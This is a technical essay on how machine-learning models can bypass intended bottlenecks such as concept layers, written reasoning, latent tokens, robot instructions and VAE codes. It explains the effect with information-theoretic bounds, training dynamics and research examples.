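# Shortcut learning when a model can see information that should pass through a bottleneck

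## What it means for a model to bypass its bottleneck

A machine-learning model bypasses its bottleneck when it reaches its answers without using an intermediate step that its designers meant those answers to depend on. Suppose a team builds a system to answer questions about photographs. One part writes a short note describing the photograph, such as "two dogs on a beach, the smaller one in a red collar", and another part reads the note and answers the question. The team wants the note because a person can read and correct it. Since notes leave things out, the team also shows the photograph to the answering part. After training, the system does well, but this doesn't show whether the answering part uses the note. It may work from the photograph alone, in which case it would have given the same answers with a note about a different photograph.

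Let x be the inputs (here the photograph and the question), z the note and y the answer. Information can travel from x to y either through z or directly. The note is a *channel*, an intermediate variable that designers intend to carry information to the answer, and the path around it is a *direct route*. A *bypass* occurs when the model answers by the direct route, so that the channel's content has little or no effect on the answer. A channel is a *bottleneck* only if it is the sole route by which information can reach y.

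A channel is not a bottleneck if information can also take a direct route around it, even if the model's name says "bottleneck". A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people understand, such as whiskers and a tail, from an image, and then predicts the label, such as cat, from those concepts. The choice of concepts limits how accurate the model can be. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a family of models that avoid this limit by also using other information from the input. Some of them are still called concept bottleneck models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists several examples, including hybrid concept bottleneck models, which place extra activations computed from the input next to the concepts.

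A model can have a direct route from the input to the answer without bypassing its channel. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reason in a short run of internal vectors, z, instead of words. The answering part computes p(y | x, z), the probability of each answer given the inputs and the channel. For the model to count as using z, disabling z with x fixed must change these probabilities, but the model can use x as well. Even this is a weak test, because a model can need something in the channel without using its content. A system named RoT, for example, depends on the presence of its channel but hardly on the content. Deleting or randomizing its vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, while replacing them with vectors from a different problem gave an accuracy of 0.42.

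Ordinary training does not rule this out. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to lower the *training loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. For the answer, the usual loss is −log p(y | x, z), which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Designers often add a term that pulls z toward a reference c, such as a correct note:

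loss = −log p(y | x, z) + λ · (distance between z and c),

where λ sets the weight of the added term. Wei and colleagues point out that both terms can be low in a model whose answers are the same for every z. The added term shapes what z contains and the answer term rewards correct answers, but neither requires the answers to come from z. The photograph system could write excellent notes, answer well, and make no use of the notes. Reading z can lower the answer loss by no more than the uncertainty about z that remains once the model has x, a bound that *APT* (2026) derives for robot instructions.

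### Shortcut learning

Bypassing a bottleneck is one form of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. *Shortcuts*, a popular account by the same team in The Gradient, explains that location and shape both solved the training task, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer the one people had in mind. The team also describes a similar case in animals,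 in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color but were actually smelling the paint, and lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell.

Geirhos and colleagues mention two cases that are closer to bypassing a bottleneck, both of which leave an entire input unused. Some networks produce plausible captions without using the image, and others answer questions about a movie they haven't been shown.

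Their definition still does not quite cover bypass. A shortcut in their sense produces wrong answers when conditions change, but a bypass may never do so. The photograph could be a better basis for answering than the note in every setting anyone tries, in which case the direct route gives correct answers even on unfamiliar data. The intended route has still failed, and measuring accuracy alone will not reveal this. How much the failure matters depends on where the content of the channel comes from.

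### External and derived channels

An *external channel* brings in information that the other inputs need not contain. If the person who took the photograph had written the note, it could have named the beach. A robot's instruction is also an external channel. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Their designers want the instruction to determine what the robot does, but the scene often already reveals the task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model without instructions. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the model that received instructions. On a test set where the same scene allows several tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time and the model with them 97.4%. The first comparison shows how little the tabletop tasks required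 the instruction, but it doesn't show that the full model ignored it. The 97.4% result shows that a model of this type can follow instructions when the scene leaves the task open.

Changing one input while keeping the other fixed can show whether a model actually neglects the changed input. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports a test in which the scene stayed as it was in training but the instruction named a different object. Three models (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) still moved to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. Models of the π family failed in the opposite way, going to where the requested object had been during training even after it had been moved. For those models, the camera image was the neglected external channel and the instruction was the direct route.

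If a model neglects an external channel, the problem stays hidden as long as the channel's content agrees with the other inputs, but the model behaves wrongly when they conflict. In the experiments of *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), visual cues matched the instruction throughout training. When the researchers then tested the baseline model with cues that contradicted the instruction, it followed the cues.

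A *derived channel* is one that the system computes from inputs the answering part can also see. It adds no new facts about the case, and at best puts them into a form that is easier to use. Written reasoning is a familiar example, because a language model writes out its steps before answering while the question remains in view. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. On grade-school math problems, 94.5% of the continuations passed over the corrupted step without comment and still reached the right answer (silent bypass), while 3.9% ended in a wrong one. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, silent bypass fell to 37.4% and wrong answers rose to 40.9%. The wrong-answer figures are more reliable, because the split between silent bypass and open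 self-correction changed a great deal with the wording of the instructions to the AI judge that sorted the continuations. Silent bypass of one step also doesn't show that the whole chain had no effect, since the model may have written the remaining steps correctly and used those.

The other example is *latent tokens*, internal vectors that a model generates in place of words. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) examines four models that produce such tokens as a kind of intermediate picture. For most of these models, the training targets for the tokens came from crops of an image that the model could already see. One version of a model named LanteRn answered 78% of held-out questions correctly, both with its own tokens and with tokens made from an unrelated image.

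A model may thus ignore a derived channel without losing accuracy, but its designers lose what they wanted the channel for, including explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. It got the sum right, but when asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits, which told the reader little about how it had computed the answer.

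Bypassing the bottleneck also makes it harder to correct a model's predictions by editing its concepts. In a concept model, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present" and let the system recompute its prediction, but the correction changes little if the prediction depends on the direct route. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models with higher scores for the integrity of their concept representations gained more accuracy from correct concept values and lost more from incorrect ones. The paper treats this association across models as consistent with reduced bypassing, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

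### Bypass, collapse and leakage

Researchers often discuss bypass, collapse and leakage together, but the three faults need different repairs. *Bypass* is a fault in the answering part, whose answers hardly change when the content of z changes. In *collapse*, z has nearly the same content for every example, as if every note read "a photograph of some things". In *leakage*, z carries information it was not meant to carry, as if the wording of a note about dogs revealed the answer to a question about the weather.

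A channel can collapse without a bypass if the model learns to use the channel's content but doesn't learn to produce useful content itself. Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with latent tokens that encoded a picture of the rotation. The model solved 86% of the puzzles when given *oracle content*, meaning the correct tokens, but only 30% when given tokens from a random puzzle, where guessing gives 25%. Its answers therefore depended on what the tokens contained. With tokens it generated itself, it solved only 33%. Those tokens were almost identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The correct tokens were also much alike, at 0.90.

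Bypass can also occur without leakage, and it can even make leakage scores look good. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four concept models, measured as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. The highest score was 0.1084. ECBM scored 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its low score was not a sign of a sound bottleneck.

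Usage varies in the literature. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side routes as a form of leakage because they let information outside the concepts influence the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes leakage that can occur even when z is the only route to the label. It criticizes training that requires each component of z to predict its concept but does not stop the component from encoding more, in the worst case the entire input.

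### Ablations and probes

An *ablation* removes or replaces part of a model's input or internal state to see what changes. A *content replacement* is an ablation that keeps the channel in place but fills it with another example's content or a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an ablation's necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before. For the RoT figures above, this score is about 0.98 when the experimenter deletes the vectors and about 0.02 when the experimenter substitutes another problem's vectors, so it depends heavily on what, if anything, replaces them.

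A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a model's internal states. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in the states from another image at those positions left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but the same swap could change the prediction from one to two. In a different setting, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing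 features that mattered only to the probe.

A probe can therefore recover information from a channel even when ablating that channel barely affects accuracy. Wei and colleagues found this in a second latent-reasoning system, DLR-SFT, which stores its intermediate steps as discrete codes. A decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the codes, but deleting them lowered accuracy only from 0.53 to 0.51. Hiding the question from the part of the model that produces the answer lowered accuracy to 0.01.

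## Why training can favour ignoring the channel

A model that ignores its channel loses the information about the answer that the channel would have added, which is often very little. Information theory gives a way to calculate this loss, starting from a measure of uncertainty called *entropy*.

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log(1/p), so rarer outcomes are more surprising. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the average surprise over its outcomes, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Entropy is also a lower bound on the average code length needed to communicate the outcomes (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

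*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. *Conditional mutual information*, I(Y;Z|X), is the amount by which learning Z as well reduces that remaining uncertainty:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z).

If a photograph already settles the answer to a question, H(Y|X) is zero and a note about the photograph has nothing left to reduce.

### The most a channel can take off the loss

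The answer loss, −log p(y | x, z), measures how surprising the correct answer is under the model's probabilities. We can derive a limit on the channel's contribution in four steps.

1. A model that reads both x and z cannot bring its average loss below H(Y|X,Z). It reaches that floor if its probabilities match the true ones.
2. A model that reads only x has a higher floor, H(Y|X).
3. The gap between the floors is H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), which is I(Y;Z|X). This is the most that reading z can take off the best loss attainable from x alone.
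4. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity equals H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y). If the channel's content is discrete, as text is, the second term cannot be negative, and therefore I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Z|X).

The last step means that a channel adds little if its content is predictable from x, no matter how important that content is to the task.

Suppose a robot works in 100 equally common scenes. In 95 of them only one instruction ever occurs. In the other 5 there are two equally likely instructions, which call for different actions. The uncertainty about the instruction is 0 bits in the first group and 1 bit in the second, so

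H(Z|X) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits.

A policy that never reads the instruction is right in all of the 95 unambiguous scenes and half the time in the 5 ambiguous ones, so its accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%. A team that looks only at this average would see a nearly perfect policy, even though it does no better than chance in the ambiguous scenes. If all 100 scenes had two equally likely instructions, H(Z|X) would be 1 bit and the same policy would be right 50% of the time.

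*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound for robot policies and concludes that training produces a policy that ignores language, because such a policy is simpler and its loss is only slightly higher. The bound alone doesn't show this. In the example, a policy that reads the instruction can reach a loss of 0, while one that ignores it can't get below 0.05 bits, so the best policy still reads it. The bound gives the size of the incentive to read the instruction, but whether a small incentive is enough depends on the course of training.

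### Channels that add only computation

A derived channel offers no incentive of this kind. If the system computes z from x by a fixed rule, anyone who knows x can work out z, so H(Z|X) = 0 and I(Y;Z|X) = 0. A language model usually samples its reasoning at random, so the same question can lead to different chains and H(Z|X) is above zero. But the random draws have no connection to the correct answer beyond what the question already provides, and I(Y;Z|X) is still zero. (Reference reasoning in a training set can be an exception, if its writer knew something about the answer that the question doesn't determine.)

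Yet working through a problem in steps helps people, and often models. The bound misses this because H(Y|X) describes a predictor with unlimited computing power. For such a predictor, a hard math problem and its solution are equally informative.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) removed this assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their main example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. To anyone who can't break the code it is close to worthless. Their definition therefore starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors available to whoever has to make the prediction, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain kind. The uncertainty that remains is then the lowest average loss that any member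 of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V,

where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The *predictive V-information*, or usable information, from X to Y is the reduction in this loss that seeing X makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, these become the ordinary Shannon quantities. The *data processing inequality* then applies, so no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. With any smaller family, computation can create usable information.

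The definition requires "optional ignorance", meaning that the family must include predictors that ignore their input. This ensures that extra information never makes the best prediction worse. Xu, Zhao and colleagues remark that many machine-learning models satisfy the condition, often by setting some weights to zero. A bypass also requires the ability to ignore an input. If the answering part can give the channel zero weight, a solution that ignores the channel is always available.

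To measure what a channel adds for a model that already has x, one needs a conditional version. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) supply it in *Conditional probing*, where they ask what a network's internal representation reveals beyond some baseline. With x as the baseline and the channel as the representation, it reads

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z).

The channel can greatly reduce a predictor's loss even when I(Y;Z|X) is zero. For example, let x be 20 random bits, let y be 1 if the number of ones in x is odd and 0 otherwise, and let z be a note of whether that number is odd. A logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, and no single bit of x is correlated with y, so from x alone it can't do better than guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Given z, it can bring the loss as close to 0 as one likes. The channel therefore removes almost 1 bit of loss for this predictor,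 but doesn't help a network that can count the ones itself.

The value of a derived channel thus depends on the part of the model that reads it, and falls to zero as that part becomes able to do the intermediate work itself. Jia and Mu's results fit this account, since Gemma ignored corrupted steps far more often on grade-school math than on harder problems, although the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. Viveiros and colleagues give a similar explanation for latent visual tokens, where even the correct tokens did little to help models predict the answer during training. A channel can also fail because its content is in the wrong form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may contain a lot of information about the answer but encode it so nonlinearly that little of it is usable.

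Hewitt and colleagues estimate the conditional quantity by training two predictors from the same family, one on the baseline and the representation and the other on the baseline and a constant, then taking the difference in their performance. On ELMo, an older language model, the usual comparison gave the first layer 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech and the second layer 0.16. Conditioning on the word's own embedding changed these to 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less than it seemed. These figures don't isolate the value of computation, because the baseline was a single word and the layers had access to the whole sentence. To isolate that value for a derived channel, the baseline has to be everything the answering part can see.

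Finzi and colleagues address the same puzzle for training data. AlphaZero learned to play games at a superhuman level from their rules and a training algorithm, without human data, yet classical theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. They also answer that information depends on the observer's computing resources. They propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure an observer with limited computing resources can extract from a dataset, regardless of the task. This task independence makes epiplexity useful for choosing data, but conditional usable information measures more directly what one channel adds to one answer.

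### How the error signal fades

A channel may be worth something and still go unused, because the direct route is often quicker to learn. Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. Take a yes-or-no answer, coded as t = 1 or 0. The model computes a score s and turns it into a probability p of "yes". For any parameter θ in the part that produces the channel, the chain rule gives

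gradient = (p − t) × (effect of z on s) × (effect of θ on z).

The first factor is the model's error on the example, which every route to the answer shares. At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so the error is about 0.5 in size. Once the direct route brings the probability of the correct answer to 0.99, the error is 0.01 and the signal reaching the channel is fifty times weaker, even if the direct route produced all of the improvement. The second factor will also be small if the answering part has not yet learned to use z, and the gradient for the weights that read z contains the same shrinking error.

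In the robot example, this signal becomes weak but doesn't vanish. Suppose the model chooses between two actions in each scene. Once the direct route has fitted the 95 unambiguous scenes, their errors are close to 0, while the 5 ambiguous scenes keep an error of 0.5. The average error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.025 and can't go lower until the model reads the instruction, which it may still learn to do with enough training. For a derived channel, the direct route may be able to fit every example, and the signal then vanishes because there is no error left to train the channel.

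*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves a version of this for a simplified network. If the output layer can fit the targets exactly from its existing features, and training includes no penalty on large weights, the gradient reaching those features decays exponentially to zero. When the features computed from x are enough for an exact fit, the gradient reaching the channel's features decays in the same way.

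Adding a loss term that pulls z toward a reference doesn't restore the training signal, because only the answer loss trains the weights that read the channel.

#### Experiments on competing features and inputs

The clearest experiments concern two features of one input. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* to describe how a frequent feature can leave too little gradient for the network to learn others. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, and the network learned to classify them only by brightness.

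*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can produce this effect. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When a slight shift of the points left a narrow gap between the groups, the network used the horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimizer and standard methods such as dropout did not change this. A penalty on the size of the network's output scores helped, because it stops the stronger feature from driving the loss on each example toward zero. The paper also proves that, for two coupled features in a linearized network, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

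The same paper notes that starvation can prevent overfitting by leaving the other features unlearned, if the dominant feature is equally reliable at test time. This justifies starvation when the goal is accuracy, but not when designers want the channel for explanation or control.

Other experiments use separate inputs, which is closer to the case of a channel and a direct route. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) trained networks on pairs of inputs, with many different learning rates and random starting points. On every task, many models relied on one input and neglected the other. *RollingQ* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied models that combine sound and video through attention, which should give more weight to whichever input is more informative for the example. On a dataset of audio-visual clips, the attention model was 67.0% accurate, slightly below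 the 68.0% of a model with fixed weights. When the researchers replaced the sound with random noise, the model still gave most of its attention to the sound.

Their explanation is a feedback loop. The gradients for the two input encoders share the error factor, but each also grows with the attention its input gets. The input that is more useful early on gets more attention, so its encoder improves faster and the input gets still more attention. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in models that join the features of several inputs, and cites a theoretical result that an early phase of relying on one input can leave a lasting bias that rebalancing the gradients can't fully correct. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) calculates the length of this phase for networks without nonlinear units and finds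 that it is longer when the inputs merge at a later layer.

#### Losing the hard step to an easy one

Training can make later steps so easy that a language model loses the signal it needs to learn a difficult earlier step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* with a graph in which several paths lead out from a starting node. The model must write out the path to a given goal. Only the first move requires planning, because the model has to choose among the paths. After that, each node leads to just one new node.

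In ordinary training, the model sees the correct path so far when it predicts each node. It can therefore fit every node after the first by looking up which node follows the previous one, without working out how the path reaches the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. The first node then becomes unlearnable because the model has lost the supervision that the later nodes could have provided. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as insufficient gradient signal for the early decision. At test time the model has to choose the first node itself, and if it chooses wrongly, the rest of the path is wrong too. More data doesn't help, because the cheat would fit the later nodes equally well in an infinite training set.

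Here the revealed part of the answer is the direct route, and the plan is the intermediate step that the model never learns. The plan is not an explicit channel in this experiment, but the example shows that losing the training signal can leave a model unable to do something it needs to do at test time, rather than merely leaving a component unused.

### When using the channel has a price

In the cases so far, reading the channel costs nothing. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) differs because its training loss includes a charge for putting information into the channel. A VAE learns to generate examples such as sentences or images by way of a compact code. Its encoder turns an example y into a probability distribution over codes, q(z|y), and training draws a code z from it. A decoder then assigns the example a probability given the code, p(y|z). (Papers on VAEs usually write x for the example.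 It is y here because it is what the decoder has to predict.) The loss is

loss = average of −log p(y|z) + KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z)).

The *prior*, p(z), is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The second term is therefore zero only if the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every example, and it is positive whenever the code carries information.

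A simple decoder predicts each part of the example from the code alone, so it must use the code. An *autoregressive* decoder predicts each word or pixel from the code and the words or pixels before it, so it also gets information about the example that hasn't passed through the code. VAEs with such decoders often end in *posterior collapse*, where the encoder's distribution matches the prior and the decoder ignores the code. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) separates this failure into two parts. In "inference collapse", the encoder's output doesn't depend on the example, which is collapse in the sense used so far. In "model collapse", the decoder's output doesn't depend on the code, which is a bypass.

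#### The bits-back argument

Many researchers attribute posterior collapse to difficulties in optimization. Early in training the code contains little information about the input, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to remove that information and avoid the KL penalty on it. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argue in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that this is only part of the explanation, and that a VAE with a strong decoder should usually ignore its code even with perfect optimization.

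Their argument treats the VAE as a way of sending data. A sender who wants to communicate y first sends a code z, at a cost of −log p(z), and then sends whatever is needed to recover y from z, at a cost of −log p(y|z). This is wasteful, because the sender drew z at random from q(z|y) and many other codes would have served. The sender can use that freedom to transmit part of a second message by letting its bits determine which z to draw. The receiver recovers y, runs the same encoder, and reads off those bits. This gives back −log q(z|y), which is why the method has the name *bits-back coding*. The net expected length is

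average of [log q(z|y) − log p(z) − log p(y|z)],

which equals the VAE's training loss. By the rules of probability, p(z) × p(y|z) = p(y) × p(z|y), where p(y) is the probability that the whole model gives to the example and p(z|y) is the *true posterior*, the distribution of codes that the decoder and prior together imply for it. Substituting this gives

expected length = average of [−log p(y) + KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z|y))].

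The first term measures how well the model predicts the data, and it can't fall below the entropy of the data. The second penalises any mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior.

Suppose the entropy of the data is 100 bits per example and the decoder can reach it without the code. If a solution ignores the code, its true posterior equals the prior, which the encoder can easily match, so the total is 100 bits. A solution that uses the code can't get the first term below 100 bits, and its true posterior will usually be too complicated for the encoder to match exactly. If the mismatch adds 2 bits, the total is 102 bits, and it would equal 100 only if the encoder matched the posterior exactly.

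The argument holds only if the decoder can model the data without the code. If it can model only some of the structure, the code is useful for the rest. Chen and colleagues take advantage of this by letting the decoder see only a small window of pixels around the one it is predicting. It can then handle texture by itself, but it needs the code for the shapes of objects.

A more recent model uses its code when the direct route doesn't fully determine the target. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes a model that predicts a representation of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts and a code. The prior depends on the visible parts, so the penalty applies only to what the code adds beyond them. The predictor outputs a single guess for each code, so it needs different codes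 to produce different completions. When the researchers sampled several codes and turned the predictions back into pictures, the pictures differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions such as sky or grass, where the surroundings determine what is there. Within an image, the variation was only weakly correlated with the model's error (0.16 on average).

#### Remedies and their costs

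A weaker decoder can do less without the code. Designers can weaken it by hiding some of the previous words at random, limiting the window of pixels it sees, or choosing a simpler network. But a weaker decoder models the data less well wherever the code doesn't make up the difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Chen and colleagues' model needed about 2.95 bits for each color value, compared with 2.92 for a strong autoregressive model without a code.

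**KL annealing** starts training with no penalty for using the code, so the decoder can learn to use it, and then gradually raises the penalty to its full value. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, object that the schedule is hard to tune and that for most of training the loss is not a valid bound on how well the model predicts the data. Annealing also ends with the original loss, so if ignoring the code is the best solution to that loss, it is still the best solution after annealing.

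**Free bits** remove the penalty on information in the code up to a set amount, so reducing the information below that amount does not improve the objective. This changes the objective permanently. Razavi and colleagues found the abrupt change at the threshold hard to optimize, and a smoother version can again leave an objective that does not correspond to a valid bound.

*Preventing Posterior Collapse with δ-VAEs* proposes keeping the loss and the decoder unchanged but choosing encoder and prior distributions that can never coincide, so the divergence penalty cannot reach zero. For sequences, the prior makes each code resemble the one before it, while the encoder draws each code independently. The divergence then has a guaranteed minimum, δ. The model incurs this minimum whether or not it uses the code, so it may as well use it. On CIFAR-10 the model needed at most 2.83 bits per color value,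 the same as its decoder without a code. The method creates a mismatch between the prior and the codes the decoder receives in training, and the best results required a second, separately trained prior.

A minimum divergence from the prior does not guarantee that the code is informative. If the encoder gives every example the same bell curve, with the prior's mean but a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the divergence is about 0.14 bits per dimension, yet the code carries no information about the example. Razavi and colleagues call a positive divergence a necessary condition for a meaningful code. It doesn't replace a test of whether the decoder's output changes with the code's content.

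They also explain why a code for a sequence has to carry information about later steps. If each code helps to predict only the current step, it can reduce the prediction loss by at most the penalty for using it. If it helps with several later steps, the model incurs the penalty once but reduces the loss at each of those steps. For this reason they prevent the encoder from using the past, which the decoder can already see. Even then, the code can't help if the decoder already predicts the data perfectly without it.

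#### Best solution or failed optimization?

He et al. attribute the problem to how training unfolds. In their account, the decoder starts to use the code early on, but the encoder lags behind. The mismatch penalty, KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z|y)), then pulls the decoder back toward a solution that ignores the code, and training gets stuck there even if a better solution exists.

To check this, they trained a VAE with a one-number code on artificial sequences and tracked 500 examples. For some examples, the true posterior moved away from the prior, as expected when the decoder starts to use the code. The encoder's distribution did not move, and the true posterior eventually returned to the prior. When they instead trained the encoder until it stopped improving before each decoder update, both distributions moved together and the collapse did not occur. The extra encoder updates take computing time, but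 they were usually needed only for the first five passes through the data. The loss was still the standard one, and on text and image benchmarks the resulting models predicted new data better than strong autoregressive models.

These results are compatible with the argument of Chen and colleagues, which assumes a decoder that can model the data alone. The decoders that He and colleagues used evidently could not, because the code improved predictions. The δ-VAE result on CIFAR-10 looks more like the case Chen and colleagues describe, because the code brought no improvement over the decoder alone. Which explanation applies therefore depends on the decoder and the data. One can find out by comparing the collapsed model with a model that uses its code, under the same loss. If the model that uses its code achieves a lower loss, better optimization may be enough. Otherwise, designers who want the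 code to be used have to change the loss, the decoder or the data.

The same distinction applies when there is no penalty for using the channel. In the robot example, the best policy reads the instruction, so a policy that ignores it has not finished learning. Giving the ambiguous scenes more weight would strengthen the training signal for reading it. With a derived channel, if the answering part can produce the answer without it, ignoring the channel is already one of the best solutions, so longer training does not push the model to use it.

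## Checking whether the training data require the channel

Before training, a team can estimate how much an external channel could contribute by trying to predict its content, z, from the other inputs, x. The better the prediction, the smaller H(Z|X), which limits how much reading z can reduce the loss. This check does not help with a derived channel, because the system computes its content from x.

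### Counting and predicting

If the examples fall into natural groups, the team can estimate H(Z|X) by counting. For a robot dataset, they group the episodes by starting scene and count how often each task occurs in each group. Suppose that in 100 of 200 episodes the robot faces a closed drawer, and the task is always to open it. In the other 100 it faces a bowl, a stove and a rack, and the task is to put the bowl on the stove in 60 episodes and on the rack in 40. The uncertainty about the task is 0 bits in the first group and 0.97 bits in the second, so H(Z|X) is about 0.49 bits. Always guessing the scene's most common task would be right 80% of the time. It also helps to check each group separately, because the average can hide ambiguous scenes.

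Three details affect the result.

- The team should count tasks, not wordings. If half of the annotators write "open the drawer" and half write "pull the drawer open", the wording adds 1 bit of uncertainty but tells the robot nothing about what to do.
- It should count episodes, not frames. As *APT* points out, all the frames of a demonstration share one instruction, so a million frames may contain only a few thousand instructions.
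- It should use the first frame of each episode. Later frames show the arm already moving toward its target, which reveals the task even in an ambiguous scene.

If the inputs are too varied to group, the team can train a classifier to predict the task from x and score it on new episodes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* trains a small classifier on the average of a robot model's visual features, though as part of a repair. No predictor can have an expected loss below H(Z|X), so the classifier's loss is an upper estimate of the uncertainty about the task given x. A low loss therefore shows that x largely reveals the task, but a high loss may only mean that the classifier is weak.

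A near-perfect score means that a model could fit the training data almost as well without the channel. Accuracy on similar data then can't show whether the model has learned to use it. The score does not prove that the model will ignore the channel, because models trained on the same data differ. In one experiment in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the camera angle always revealed which of two tasks the robot had to do. When the researchers tested angles that contradicted the instruction, a model named π0 followed the angle in 99% of episodes, while the smaller SmolVLA never did. (SmolVLA still completed the instructed task in only 10% of them.)

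### Meta-learning models that ignore their examples

*Meta-learning* trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. For each task, the model receives some solved examples and then a new input to answer. The examples are an external channel, and the new input is a direct route to the answer. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker et al., 2019) showed that the model may ignore the examples if a single function can solve every training task.

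In one task, a network had to say how far an object in an image had turned from its reference position. Each object had its own reference position, which the solved examples revealed. But the training set had only 50 objects, so the network could memorize their reference positions, recognize the object and answer without the examples. This failed on 15 new objects, whose reference positions it had not memorized.

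Yin and colleagues define *complete memorization* as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the model's answer, D the solved examples, x the new input and θ the weights learned across all tasks. In words, once we know the input and the weights, the examples tell us nothing more about what the model will answer. This is a bypass in which D is the channel. It does harm when the correct answer depends on D much more than the model's answer does.

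This kind of memorization differs from ordinary overfitting because the model can do well on new images of the 50 training objects. The data check should therefore score its predictor on new examples from the *training* tasks. A classifier tested on unseen objects couldn't predict their reference positions, and the team might wrongly conclude that training requires the examples.

#### Mutually exclusive tasks and label shuffling

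Tasks are *mutually exclusive* if no single function can solve all of them. Designers of image-classification tasks usually ensure this by *label shuffling*, which renumbers the classes at random for each task. Suppose each task has five classes, numbered 1 to 5. If cats are always number 2, the model can memorize that. With shuffling, cats may be number 2 in one task and number 5 in the next. A picture of a cat alone then leaves five equally likely answers, or 2.3 bits of uncertainty, and the model has to use the task's examples to find the right one. If it ignores them, it is right 20% of the time.

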